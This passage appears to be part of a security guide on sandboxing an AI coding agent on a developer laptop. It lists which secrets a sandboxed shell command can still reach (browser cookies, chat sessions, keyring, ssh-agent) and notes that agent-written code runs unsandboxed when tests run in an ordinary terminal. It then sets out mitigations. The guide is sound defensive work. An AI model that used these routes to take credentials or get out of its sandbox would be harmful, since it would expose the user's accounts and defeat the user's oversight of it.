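Suppose the developer on the example laptop turns on Claude Code's sandbox and changes nothing else. A shell command can no longer read the API token in the editor's environment. It can still copy the console cookie from Firefox's database and the chat client's session from its profile. If the socket filter is missing, it can also request the mail password from the keyring and have ssh-agent sign a login. The network limits would hinder a command that tried to send these secrets out directly. The harness, hooks and local MCP servers keep all the access they had.

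Adding deny rules for the home directory and installing the socket filter closes most of the remaining routes for shell commands. For an unattended session or a stranger's repository, the developer would do better to run the whole agent in a container or virtual machine that contains only the project folder. The agent's GitHub token should work only for that repository. The agent then can't reach secrets held by the browser, editor, chat client or keyring. It can still read a .env file in the project folder, so the developer should replace any production password there with one for a test database.

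Code the agent writes can also leave the sandbox through the project folder. Claude Code's sandbox blocks commands from changing git hooks, editor settings and similar files that other programs run or load automatically. It can't block changes to the source code, because the developer asked for them. If the developer then runs the test suite in an ordinary terminal, the agent's code runs as user 1000, the same account as the signed-in browser and the unlocked keyring. The tests therefore need to run inside the sandbox too, at least until someone has read the changes.
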